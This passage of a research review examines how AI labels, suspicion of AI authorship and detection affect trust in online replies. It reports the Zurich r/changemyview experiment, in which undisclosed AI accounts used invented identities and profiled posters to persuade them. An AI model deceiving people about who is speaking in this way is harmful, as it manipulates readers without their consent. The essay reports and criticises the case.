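Two other findings suggest that a missing mind is not the whole explanation. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice labelled "AI" 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than advice labelled "human". The label made no difference to how easy the advice was to understand. But the label "human + AI" lowered empathy and reliability ratings just as much as "AI" alone, although a person who uses AI still has a mind. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also mention an experiment in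 which people benefited from disclosing something emotional in a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed they were talking to a person or to an AI.

### Sincerity

A thank-you note is evidence that the sender is grateful, and it is weaker evidence if software wrote it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that this accounts for much of the penalty for using AI. On their account, readers learn less about the sender from a message written with AI help, but don't take the help as a sign of coldness.

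On this account, if the label weakens evidence of any kind, it should make an apology look less warm and an accusation look less cold. Simple dislike of AI would not predict both effects. In the first of two studies, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Some participants also saw a line below the message disclosing that AI had helped to write parts of it.

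Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two. An apology rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 8/10, or 0.8, which is fairly strong evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the reader learned nothing about John's character. The AI label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the accusation weaker evidence of coldness.

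The second study added thanks and boasts, and measured how warm the sender seemed. The label lowered warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for boasts and accusations. A general prejudice against AI should have lowered it in all four cases. The two studies had only 399 participants in total, all reacting to an imagined friend, so the size of the effect in real exchanges is uncertain.

By the same logic, a condolence in a comment thread would lose value under an AI label, and an insult might hurt less. This also fits what readers told Nakano and colleagues about the apology letter. One reader who learned that AI had contributed just 10% of it wrote that they could not help questioning "whether it's truly sincere". If readers valued only the quantity of effort, 10% should have made little difference.

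### Legitimacy

Students may feel that a professor who grades essays with AI is not doing the job properly, even if the grades are accurate. They don't expect a warm relationship with whoever does the marking, but they may see the practice as illegitimate, meaning that the professor's conduct doesn't fit what others accept from someone in that role.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20%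 less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) adds that Schilke and Reimann preregistered the experiments, committing to their plans in advance, and that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to lower perceived legitimacy. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they explain that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating, so work looks less legitimate when its author discloses using AI. This overlaps with the effort explanation, but trust also fell when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. Proofreading saves an author little effort, so readers who minded only the lost effort should barely have reacted.

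Trust fell when people disclosed that they had used AI, and it fell further when a third party exposed their AI use, for example with a detection program. Keeping quiet about AI-written replies therefore benefits only people who are confident they will never be found out.

Schilke and Reimann's examples come mainly from work and teaching, where people have clear expectations of each role. Roles in online discussions are less clearly defined. A moderator, or a doctor who answers health questions, has duties that a stranger joking about football does not. Legitimacy therefore probably matters most for posters with some standing.

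More than one group of researchers has reported this finding. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists similar penalties in studies of news tasks and credibility, but effects in both directions in advertising. All the evidence it lists comes from American, Dutch and British samples. The experiment by Nakano and colleagues, which had Japanese readers, suggests that the penalty is not just a Western reaction.

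### Whether familiarity will remove the penalty

Those who think people judge the words could argue that these reactions are a prejudice against new technology that will fade, and some evidence supports them. In Yin's data, people with a neutral opinion of Bing felt 0.90 points less heard when a reply was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written. Each extra point of liking for Bing, on a scale from −3 to 3, narrowed that gap by 0.41 points, so the label would make almost no difference to someone who rated Bing at 2. But if participants rated Bing after reading the reply, as the order of the dataset suggests, a reply they liked may have improved their opinion of Bing.

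Nakano and colleagues found that the drop in ratings was smaller among people with higher AI literacy. Participants rated their own ability to use AI, recognise it and resist its influence. As the stated AI share rose, those who said they were good at using AI marked the author down less on competence. Those who said they could recognise AI marked the author down less on trustworthiness and likability, and those who felt able to resist its influence marked the author down less on caring. The readers who commented on how impressive the AI was also had well above average AI literacy scores.

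These are differences between people at one moment. Someone who likes AI will use it more and learn more about it, so the result doesn't show that a reader who dislikes AI would become less hostile to it with practice. Schilke and Reimann give a direct reason to doubt that, since even participants who knew AI well and used it often trusted people less after a disclosure. A positive view of technology reduced this loss of trust only slightly.

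Schilke and Reimann wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the penalty would fade, and Wakslak, quoted by Labroots (2024), said the effects in the feeling-heard experiment may change. Comparing studies from different years doesn't settle the question, because the results of Festor and colleagues suggest a shrinking penalty and those of Ballot and colleagues a growing one. Measuring the same readers over several years would answer it better. Perry, one of the researchers on the nine empathy studies, expects familiarity to make matters worse, and warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated.

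Part of the penalty looks like a mistake that experience could correct. Yin's participants thought a reply summarised their situation less accurately when it was labelled as AI, although the label does not change the summary. Readers who found a text mechanical only after learning about the AI made a similar error. But a person who feels less connected to a chatbot than to a human, or less touched by a letter its sender did not write, is not making a factual mistake. That reaction would fade only if people stopped caring whether anyone was behind the reply, and the participants studied by Wenger and colleagues still mostly chose to hear from a human.

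## The view that machine replies lower trust in everyone

The penalties described so far fall on a reply labeled as AI or on the person who posted it. A third view holds that machine replies also lower trust in everyone else in the discussion, because once any reply might come from a machine, readers have a reason to doubt all of them, including the ones people wrote.

The case for this view is that a careful reply no longer proves that anyone made an effort. A chatbot can produce three thoughtful paragraphs in seconds, so readers who know this give less credit for a long reply, even when a person spent half an hour on it. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer as their own may still get most of the credit, while people who write their own replies get less than they used to. Better machine replies would not restore the lost trust, because readers would still be unsure who wrote what.

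A general loss of trust would be a form of spillover, a change in how people regard human-written replies because machine replies are present or suspected. Most experiments on labels could not detect this loss, because they measure how a label affects the reply that carries it. For example, they would miss it if an AI-labelled comment also made readers slightly warier of the twenty human comments around it.

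### The replicant effect

The idea that suspicion can hurt human writers predates fluent chatbots. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) had Americans judge Airbnb hosts from short profiles. People had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what participants believed about how the profiles were written. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the host would keep a clean home, care about their needs and deal with them honestly. The trust score was the average of the three ratings.

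In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the hosts had written their own profiles. They showed the rest a ten-second video of an invented AI system and told them it had written all the profiles. The analysis included 389 people, and the average score was 66.64 in both groups.

In the second experiment, participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. They rated who had written each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". Among profiles that an earlier study had found trustworthy, trust scores were about 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The term refers to lower trust in texts that readers suspect are machine-written when those texts appear among others they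 believe are human-written.

The second experiment can't show which came first, since someone who dislikes a profile may decide that a machine wrote it. The third experiment dealt with this by choosing the suspicious profiles in advance. Eighty people rated 100 new profiles for how AI-like they seemed, and the researchers kept the 15 most AI-like and the 15 most human-like. Another 208 people then rated five of each kind. One group believed that hosts had written everything, and three groups believed that the set was mixed. These are the average trust scores, calculated from the published regression:

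| What participants believed or did | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Believed the set was mixed, saw no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed the set was mixed, saw AI labels on the AI-like profiles | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed the set was mixed, guessed each author before rating | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Hosts with AI-like profiles lost up to 5 points of trust, even though they had written the profiles themselves. This spillover supports part of the view. But hosts with human-like profiles lost none, and in two of the mixed groups they scored about 2 points higher, although that rise was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have sorted the hosts into two kinds and distrusted one, whereas under this view they would have doubted everyone.

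This is the closest existing test of a general loss of trust, but it is imprecise. For the group that guessed first, the 90% interval for human-like profiles runs from about 4 points lower to 4 points higher, so the test could have missed a moderate loss.

The first experiment also suggests that trust would recover if readers assumed that AI helped write everything. Readers of online discussions are still far from assuming that. Dibia makes the same point about books on Amazon, where buyers can suspect any title because they can't verify who wrote it.

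### Suspicion in a live conversation

The Airbnb participants never dealt with the hosts they judged. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, instead studied pairs of people talking to each other. The AI was much simpler than a modern chatbot. It was Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that users of a messaging app can click.

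The researchers had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a messaging app built for the study, and randomly chose whether each person would see smart replies. Participants could not tell which of their partner's messages were smart replies. Afterwards they guessed how often their partner had used them, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), and rated the partner's character and cooperation.

The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant they found that partner, even after the researchers accounted for the partner's actual use. People guessed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. People who distrust text because it sounds like AI are therefore probably wrong about as often as they are right, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026).

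Actual use of smart replies had the opposite effect. Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the suggestions, so they could estimate how using them affected the way people rated their partners. People whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them, probably because the suggestions tended to be cheerful.

The finding about suspicion is only a correlation, as Hohenstein and colleagues point out, and the causation may go the other way. Someone whose partner gives short, evasive answers might conclude that the partner is just clicking buttons, in which case the poor conversation caused the suspicion. The finding about actual use is stronger evidence, and it does not support the view, since AI text that nobody could identify made people like each other more.

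Later studies have found lower trust in people suspected of writing with AI in other settings, including chats, online dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). But a recipient can lose trust in the sender of one suspected email without doubting the rest of the inbox. Some evidence even suggests that AI can protect a person's reputation. In an experiment described in the review *Human 2.0?*, people whose conversation went badly tended to blame the AI that had mediated it. Hohenstein and colleagues, summarising earlier work of this kind, say that the AI took some of the blame that would otherwise have gone to the other person.

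### Small groups with AI writing aids

Anders Giovanni Møller and colleagues used a setting much closer to a comment thread in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, the simulated-discussion experiment mentioned earlier. In January 2025 they put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site that looked like Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics, in random order: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Comments from real Reddit threads started each discussion.

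A control group had no AI, while everyone in the other four conditions had one writing aid that ran on GPT-4o. The rules banned outside AI tools, and nobody learned whether any comment they read had involved AI.

| Writing aid | What it did | Participants who used it at least once | Rating of replies received, compared with control (1–5 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Answered questions in a sidebar | 94.4% | −0.18 |
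| Conversation starter | Gave ideas for answering a particular comment | 71.7% | −0.29 |
| Feedback | Advised on a draft before posting | 74.8% | −0.09 |
| Suggestions | Offered three ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral | 64.3% | +0.07 |

Comments grew longer with AI, but people liked the discussions less. Dislikes rose in all four AI conditions, and participants gave lower ratings to the replies they received in every condition except the one with ready-made replies. That exception weakens the case that readers were reacting to machine-written text, because only that aid supplied whole comments. Only the conversation starter had a statistically significant effect on ratings in the regression (p = 0.004).

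At the end, participants said whether they thought each of the others had used AI. They suspected 13.8% of the others in the control group, where nobody had an AI tool, and between 37.7% and 43.6% in the AI conditions. This fits the view that machine replies lower trust in everyone, but most of the extra suspicion may have been justified, since between 64% and 94% of participants had used their AI tool at least once. Having just received an AI tool themselves, they also had good reason to guess that others had one. Participants in the AI conditions seem to have underestimated how many of the others had used AI.

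Møller and colleagues conclude that the AI aids had a negative spillover on the conversation, including on later comments people wrote without AI. The supplementary analyses support this only indirectly. For the ratings, each participant scored up to ten replies to their own comments, and the researchers compared the average scores across conditions. These averages mix replies written with and without AI, so a lower average could mean that the AI-assisted replies were worse, that the unassisted ones were worse, or that readers had become harsher.

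A second set of analyses measured whether each comment received a reply. These account for whether the comment's writer had used the aid, but not for whether earlier comments in the thread had involved AI, which a test of spillover would need. AI-assisted comments were no less likely than others to get a reply. With the conversation starter, their odds of getting one were 35% higher.

The regression on ratings also includes no term for the discussion group. Each condition had only 27 or 28 groups, and the five people in a group rated one another's comments after the same conversation, so their ratings are not independent. The uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

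The experiment is still good evidence that AI aids can make a discussion feel worse to the people in it, even as they write more. But it does not show that participants stopped trusting human comments. Those who had the chat tool became more comfortable with AI on social media than the control group did, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

### The doubt people expect

A general loss of trust might do the most harm in mental health forums, because people go there for personal support. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant for these forums that can draft a whole reply to a post or suggest changes to one the user has written. Fifteen people with experience of these communities tried it on a copy of Reddit's interface, each answering four or five real posts, and then discussed it in interviews.

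The participants liked the replies they produced, which averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy. Several said the tool made it easier to answer posts they would otherwise have left alone. But some expected problems if everyone had it. One said that people who knew about such a tool would begin to doubt whether a person had written any given comment. Another imagined a poster wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. On their account, the harm can occur even when the replies are good and readers guess wrong about who used AI, because the possibility alone puts every comment in doubt.

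Participants expected this loss of trust, but the study did not measure whether their trust in human-written comments changed. None of them read a forum where AI assistance was common. They were acting mainly as people who give support, and Kim and colleagues warn that the participants' reflections are not direct evidence of how people seeking support would react. The interviewers had also asked about trust and authenticity, which may have prompted some of the worry. On the other hand, the sample probably leaned towards people who were open to AI, because several communities refused to let the researchers recruit and some sceptics who heard about the study declined to take part.

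Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 users of sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and the Chinese platform Zhihu, and interviewed 11 of them. Many had moved simple questions to chatbots for convenience, but they still asked other people complex questions and ones where trust mattered. This is evidence against a general collapse of trust in human answers, at least so far.

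Falling activity on these sites is weak evidence of lost trust. New questions on the programming site Stack Overflow dropped from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. The simplest explanation is that programmers now ask a chatbot. Pang and colleagues also cite research by Burtch and others in which activity held up better in Reddit's more social forums than in its technical ones. If people had been leaving because they doubted who was human, activity should have fallen more in the social forums.

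### Telling doubt apart from worse comments

If a study found that readers rate human replies lower in threads that also contain machine replies, the cause could be suspicion, as the view claims. But people might also write worse comments after a bot has made the main points, or ordinary human comments might look clumsy next to fluent machine text. *AI-human hybrid conversations* found that people replied to one another less when generic AI participants joined, but that drop also has more than one possible explanation. People may have doubted one another, or the AI may have taken up their attention.

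Machine text does not always make human comments worse, either. In two preregistered experiments with simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues found that AI-generated summaries improved the comments people wrote but reduced engagement (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, 2026).

*Man vs. machine* also gives the view less support than it might seem to. People from eleven countries rated blog posts about research, and they rated AI-written posts lower than human ones, but not when a statement disclosed the AI. The researchers interpret this as a small penalty for ambiguity. But uncertainty about authorship should have lowered the ratings of human-written posts without a statement just as much, so something about the AI text probably mattered too.

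A better test would have every reader rate the same human comments, collected in advance, so that changes in the writing could not affect the result. Researchers would vary whether the surrounding comments came from people or a machine, using a pretest to make sure that both sets were equally good. Independently of this, half the readers would see a notice that some comments in the thread might be AI-generated.

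Showing some readers the notice above a thread written entirely by people would isolate the effect of suspicion. Showing others machine comments without the notice would test whether the machine text itself changes how readers judge the comments around it. The fixed comments should include some that sound like AI, because the Airbnb results suggest that readers may suspect only a few writers. The researchers should also plan an equivalence test, since the view predicts a small loss of trust spread over many replies.

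A fixed thread cannot show whether people write worse after seeing machine replies. To test this, researchers could ask outside raters who know nothing about the AI to score the unassisted comments from live discussions. If both the participants and the outside raters score these comments lower than comments from AI-free groups, the writing has got worse. If only the participants do, the cause is more likely to be distrust. Møller and colleagues logged when each participant used an aid, so they could run much of this test on their existing discussions.

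## Whether readers can tell, and what happens when they find out

The penalties described in the last two sections apply only when readers know or suspect that a machine wrote something. Without a label, they have to guess from the text, so they may miss a machine-written reply or penalize a person whose reply they mistake for a machine's.

### Judging health advice

*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested 252 British adults on questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators verify the credentials of participating doctors. Each person read three questions, all about diabetes or all about back pain, each with one reply written either by a doctor on the forum or by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers told the model to answer as a doctor on an online forum and deleted disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", as someone passing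 off its text would.

Random guessing would get 1.5 of the three replies right on average. Participants got 2.02 right for back pain, but their score of 1.42 for diabetes was no better than chance.

Half of the participants first practised on three other replies, with feedback and notes on typical signs of AI writing, such as repetition. The practice made no measurable difference, and neither did having the condition or living with someone who had it. This is discouraging for forums that hope their experienced members will spot AI advice.

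Participants' comments suggest why the diabetes replies were harder to identify. People mentioned signs of emotion in 29 comments on the AI's diabetes replies and in one comment on its back pain replies. One participant noticed "a closeness and a certain intimacy to the language used". The AI's back pain replies more often struck people as formal, generic or repetitive, and one person's advice for making a reply sound more human was to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". People in both groups were looking for warmth and personal attention, which GPT-3.5 conveyed better in its diabetes replies.

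But each condition had only three questions, so the difference may come from those particular replies rather than the illness. GPT-3.5 is also very old.

### Posts and threads written with newer models

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, a November 2026 study, used newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small open model Gemma 3 rewrote six real posts from before 2020. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three rewritten posts, rated them before any mention of AI, and then judged whether a person had written each one without AI.

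| | Judged human | Judged AI | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original posts (214 judgements) | 144 | 48 | 22 |
| AI-rewritten posts (642 judgements) | 275 | 276 | 91 |

Participants were right in 49.1% of all judgements, which the researchers describe as near chance. This slightly understates their ability, because "don't know" counts as a miss. Among people who gave a verdict, 50% called the rewritten posts AI, compared with 25% for the originals. Blind guessing would have produced the same share for both, so readers could tell them apart somewhat, though not reliably.

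Readers gave the rewritten posts almost the same trust ratings as the originals (a difference of 0.016 points on a five-point scale). Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to spot. Readers identified 44.6% of them, compared with 38.7% of the posts from a plain request to "refine" the text. They also spotted Claude's versions more often than Gemma's (48.9% against 37.2%), although they trusted Claude's more, so a better model is not always harder to detect.

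These posts started as human drafts, which probably made them harder to identify than text written entirely by a model. Discussions generated entirely by AI are a closer match for a comment thread. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared AI-generated discussions with real Reddit conversations and mistook the AI's for the human one 39% of the time. They mentioned clues such as too much politeness, too much agreement and a lack of slang, swearing and personal stories. In an earlier experiment, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 people tried to tell bots from humans in discussion threads and did poorly.

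Other studies show similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, identifies only two studies of everyday text in which people did better than 50%. In one, women who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot reached about 85%. Talking to a suspected chatbot may help because people can ask questions and see how it responds, which they can't do when scrolling past a single comment.

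Software is much better than readers at telling AI replies from human ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a trained classifier separated the two with at least 85% accuracy for every model tested, on data from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Replies in the style of X were the hardest to classify. So AI replies differ from human ones, but mostly not in the ways readers look for.

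### Cues that mislead

In 2023, Jakesch, who led the Airbnb study, and two colleagues published a study of how well readers identify AI-written self-presentations, of the kind people write for job, dating and hospitality sites. In six experiments with 4,600 people, accuracy was 50% to 52%, according to Dibia's summary. Readers wrongly treated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. A language model can produce all three, so anyone who knows what readers look for can make machine text seem more human than text by people.

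Better cues for spotting AI text go out of date. The researcher Reinhart told WHYY, in *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, that one version of ChatGPT used present participles about five times as often as people do, but that some patterns in older versions had weakened or disappeared in newer ones. A reader who learned to spot AI text in 2024 may now be looking for patterns found only in human writing.

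Practice seems to help some readers. Dibia cites a study in which people who used language models daily for their own writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific evidence. In a thread, one such reader can tell everyone else, but the others can't easily distinguish that person from someone who is confident and wrong. Most people Pang and colleagues surveyed on knowledge-sharing sites believed they could tell AI text from human text, but their interviewees often struggled to.

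Readers might also pool their judgements. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members vote on whether pictures and videos are real, and for some posts a bot later publishes the answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, found that the community was right on 72.3% of 285 such posts, compared with 58% for always answering "real". But the forum called 55 real items AI and missed only 24 AI items, and the odds of wrongly calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. By contrast, LinkedIn readers, who had seen the posts before anyone mentioned AI, tended to assume a human author. People who are looking for AI probably identify too much content as AI. The forum judges only images and video, though, and no one has shown that a crowd would do as well with two-line comments.

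### People mistaken for bots

In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua asked why people see bots where there are none, prompted by a popular but unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, formerly research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the outlet that the story reinforces a comforting belief that political opponents aren't real.

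In an Indiana University study, *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), participants sorted 20 social media profiles into bots and people without being told how they did. Their average guess for the share of social media accounts that were bots rose from 31.9% before the task to 37.8% after it. Twitter's own figure was 5%, and a 2017 academic estimate was between 9% and 15%. These figures use different definitions of a bot, so the true share is unknown, but participants' guesses were well above all of them.

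People were also less confident after the task that they could recognise bots, with ratings falling from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Those whose confidence rose were worse at recognising them. No control group skipped the task, so answering the same questions twice could account for some of the change. Still, the result is a concern for campaigns that teach the public about bots, because thinking about bots may make people suspect more accounts without making them better at identifying the right ones.

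Politics affects whom readers suspect of being a bot. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 656 people, in which Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans. BlueSky Thinking's *Is There a Bot Behind That Tweet?* reports that Adam Waytz, Shane Schweitzer and Kyle Dobson call the general tendency "political bot bias". People attributed posts they disagreed with to bots more readily, whether a bot or a person had written them. They also trusted a post less once they thought a bot had written it, which can let them dismiss an argument without answering it.

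"Bot" has become an insult. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected about nine million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 accusing an account of being a bot. Up to 2016, the accusers mostly meant it literally. They were complaining about accounts that kept posting the same greeting or companies that sent customers canned answers, and the words used most like "bot" included "software" and "script". From 2017, the words used most like it were "troll" and "idiot", and the quarrels were increasingly about elections, vaccines and masks.

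Assenmacher and colleagues then checked 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused, using Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks. Accounts accused after 2016 looked much less automated than those accused earlier. The number of accusers was also nearly useless as evidence of automation, since its correlation with the Botometer score was only 0.08. Botometer makes mistakes, but they could explain such a sudden change only if the program had become much worse in 2017.

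These accusations were mostly about accounts, and nearly all predate ChatGPT. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) studied accusations about writing, using 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News between 2023 and 2026. The share of accusations that used a term of abuse for AI text rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" came to make up 94% of these terms. Older words for fakery, such as "shill", did not become more common in the same way, so this was not just a general rise in suspicion.

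Miklian and Katsos also matched comments accused of being AI-written with similar comments that were not. The features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused. Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusers are mainly policing who belongs in the community. Someone who calls a comment slop may not believe that a machine wrote it, so counts of accusations are a poor measure of lost trust.

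False accusations can still do harm, and some writers may be more likely to face them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason. An autistic student who was also falsely accused attributed it to her "formulaic" style. These individual reports can't establish how much more often this happens to autistic people, but they show why a forum rule that lets members report suspected AI text could do the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong.

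### The r/changemyview experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a comment changes someone's mind, they mark it with a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom. The forum had about 3.8 million members in April 2025, when its moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its users.

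Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers had posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The researchers compared replies from a model given little more than the post, replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and personalized replies. For the personalized replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A team member checked the replies for harmful content before they were posted.

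None of the accounts disclosed that their text came from AI, and some used invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers reported that the AI replies earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, a result PC Gamer put in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. This measures acceptance on a live forum by people who didn't know they were in a study, which laboratory experiments rarely do. But the human rate came from the forum's ordinary commenters, who were not randomly assigned to answer the same posts. Many of them presumably wrote only a line or two, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time.

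The deltas also don't show that people were responding only to the words. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the AI comments for persuasive tactics after Reddit authorised their release. More than two-thirds either adopted an identity or targeted the reader's, and nearly all made some claim to authority. When a supposed trauma counsellor changes someone's mind about trauma, the invented identity may be much of the reason. The experiment combined AI-written text with a false stated author, so it can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the author label.

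The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025). They called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They said they had nothing against research and had helped more than a dozen academic teams. As an acceptable alternative, they pointed to OpenAI's persuasion tests on an offline archive of the forum, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

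Many users were furious. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and issued formal legal demands against the researchers. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, three other researchers, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, wrote that there was "no question" the study was unethical, and that those who ran it had failed the people they may have manipulated.

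The University of Zurich stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

### What the case shows about discovery

The case shows that AI replies can be posted in a well-moderated forum for months, and change minds there, without the moderators noticing, and that people can be very angry when they find out. The deltas came from people the replies had persuaded, while the anger came from people who chose to comment on the announcement. These may be largely different people, so the case doesn't show that readers liked the replies until they learned that a machine had written them. Press accounts of an angry thread also don't show how most of the forum's 3.8 million members, who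 didn't comment, felt.

Users also learned from the announcement, all at once, that the comments came from AI, that some of the life stories were false, that software had profiled posters from their histories, and that they had been subjects in an experiment without agreeing to it. Human writers posing as assault survivors for research would surely have caused outrage too, so we can't tell from this case how much of the anger was about AI. A forum might hardly react if it discovered that an ordinary member had been polishing comments with a chatbot.

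An experiment can isolate the effect of finding out by revealing the author only after people have read the text. Nakano and colleagues came closest to this, because their readers rated each author once before learning about the AI and again afterward. Asking twice probably exaggerated the drop in ratings. Even so, the reaction on a forum could be stronger, because the texts in the study weren't addressed to the readers and hadn't won their sympathy with a false story.

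In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost more trust in someone whose AI use was exposed than in someone who admitted it. On r/changemyview, the researchers admitted using AI only after their experiment had ended, and did so through the moderators, so to most users it probably felt more like exposure.

None of these studies tested whether people changed their opinions back after learning that AI was involved. The LinkedIn researchers revealed the AI rewriting only in the debriefing, after the last ratings. A direct test would persuade people with an AI reply from an apparently human account, then tell half of them that AI wrote it and the other half that a person did, and measure their opinions again. Labels shown beforehand have mostly had little effect on persuasion about policy, so I expect most of the opinion change would last, but the author's reputation would fall sharply. Adding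 a false personal story to some of the replies would show whether readers object more to the false story than to the use of AI.

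## Whether the purpose of the reply decides the reaction

Someone who asks a local forum when the library closes wants the closing time, while someone who posts that their father has died wants another person to notice. The first two views could both be right if readers judge information by what it says and comfort by who wrote it. An AI label would then make a condolence considerably less comforting but barely change how readers react to a closing time.

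Opinions and expert advice fall somewhere in between. Readers want a sound argument or a correct diagnosis, but they often can't check either, so they rely partly on who wrote the reply. An AI label could hurt or help such a reply, depending on what readers believe about AI.

### Comfort

In the feeling-heard experiment, people received a reply and reported how it made them feel. The experiment could not show whether they would have chosen to go to an AI for comfort, and Wenger and colleagues designed their studies to find out.

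Participants saw two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". On each turn they read about an event and imagined it happening to them. In one event, they went to see their father, finally ready to tell him how much they cared, and found that he had died in his sleep. They wrote three words about how they would feel, chose a deck, and read and rated a reply from it. In the first two studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies.

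The third study used human replies that earlier researchers had picked for their quality, some of them written by crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for the reply to each, knowing that they would get real replies to two. Other Prolific users wrote the human replies. The participants came back later to rate the replies they had received.

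| Study | Participants | Share of choices that went to the human | Chose the human most of the time | Chose the AI most of the time | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Imagined events | 152 | 57.1% | 61% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined events | 196 | 57.8% | 69% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 3. Imagined events, better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 72% | 11% | 0.21 |
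| 4. Participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 48% | 26% | 0.26 |

The last column shows ratings of overall quality for the first study and of feeling heard for the other three. Wenger and colleagues call the combined result the "AI empathy choice paradox".

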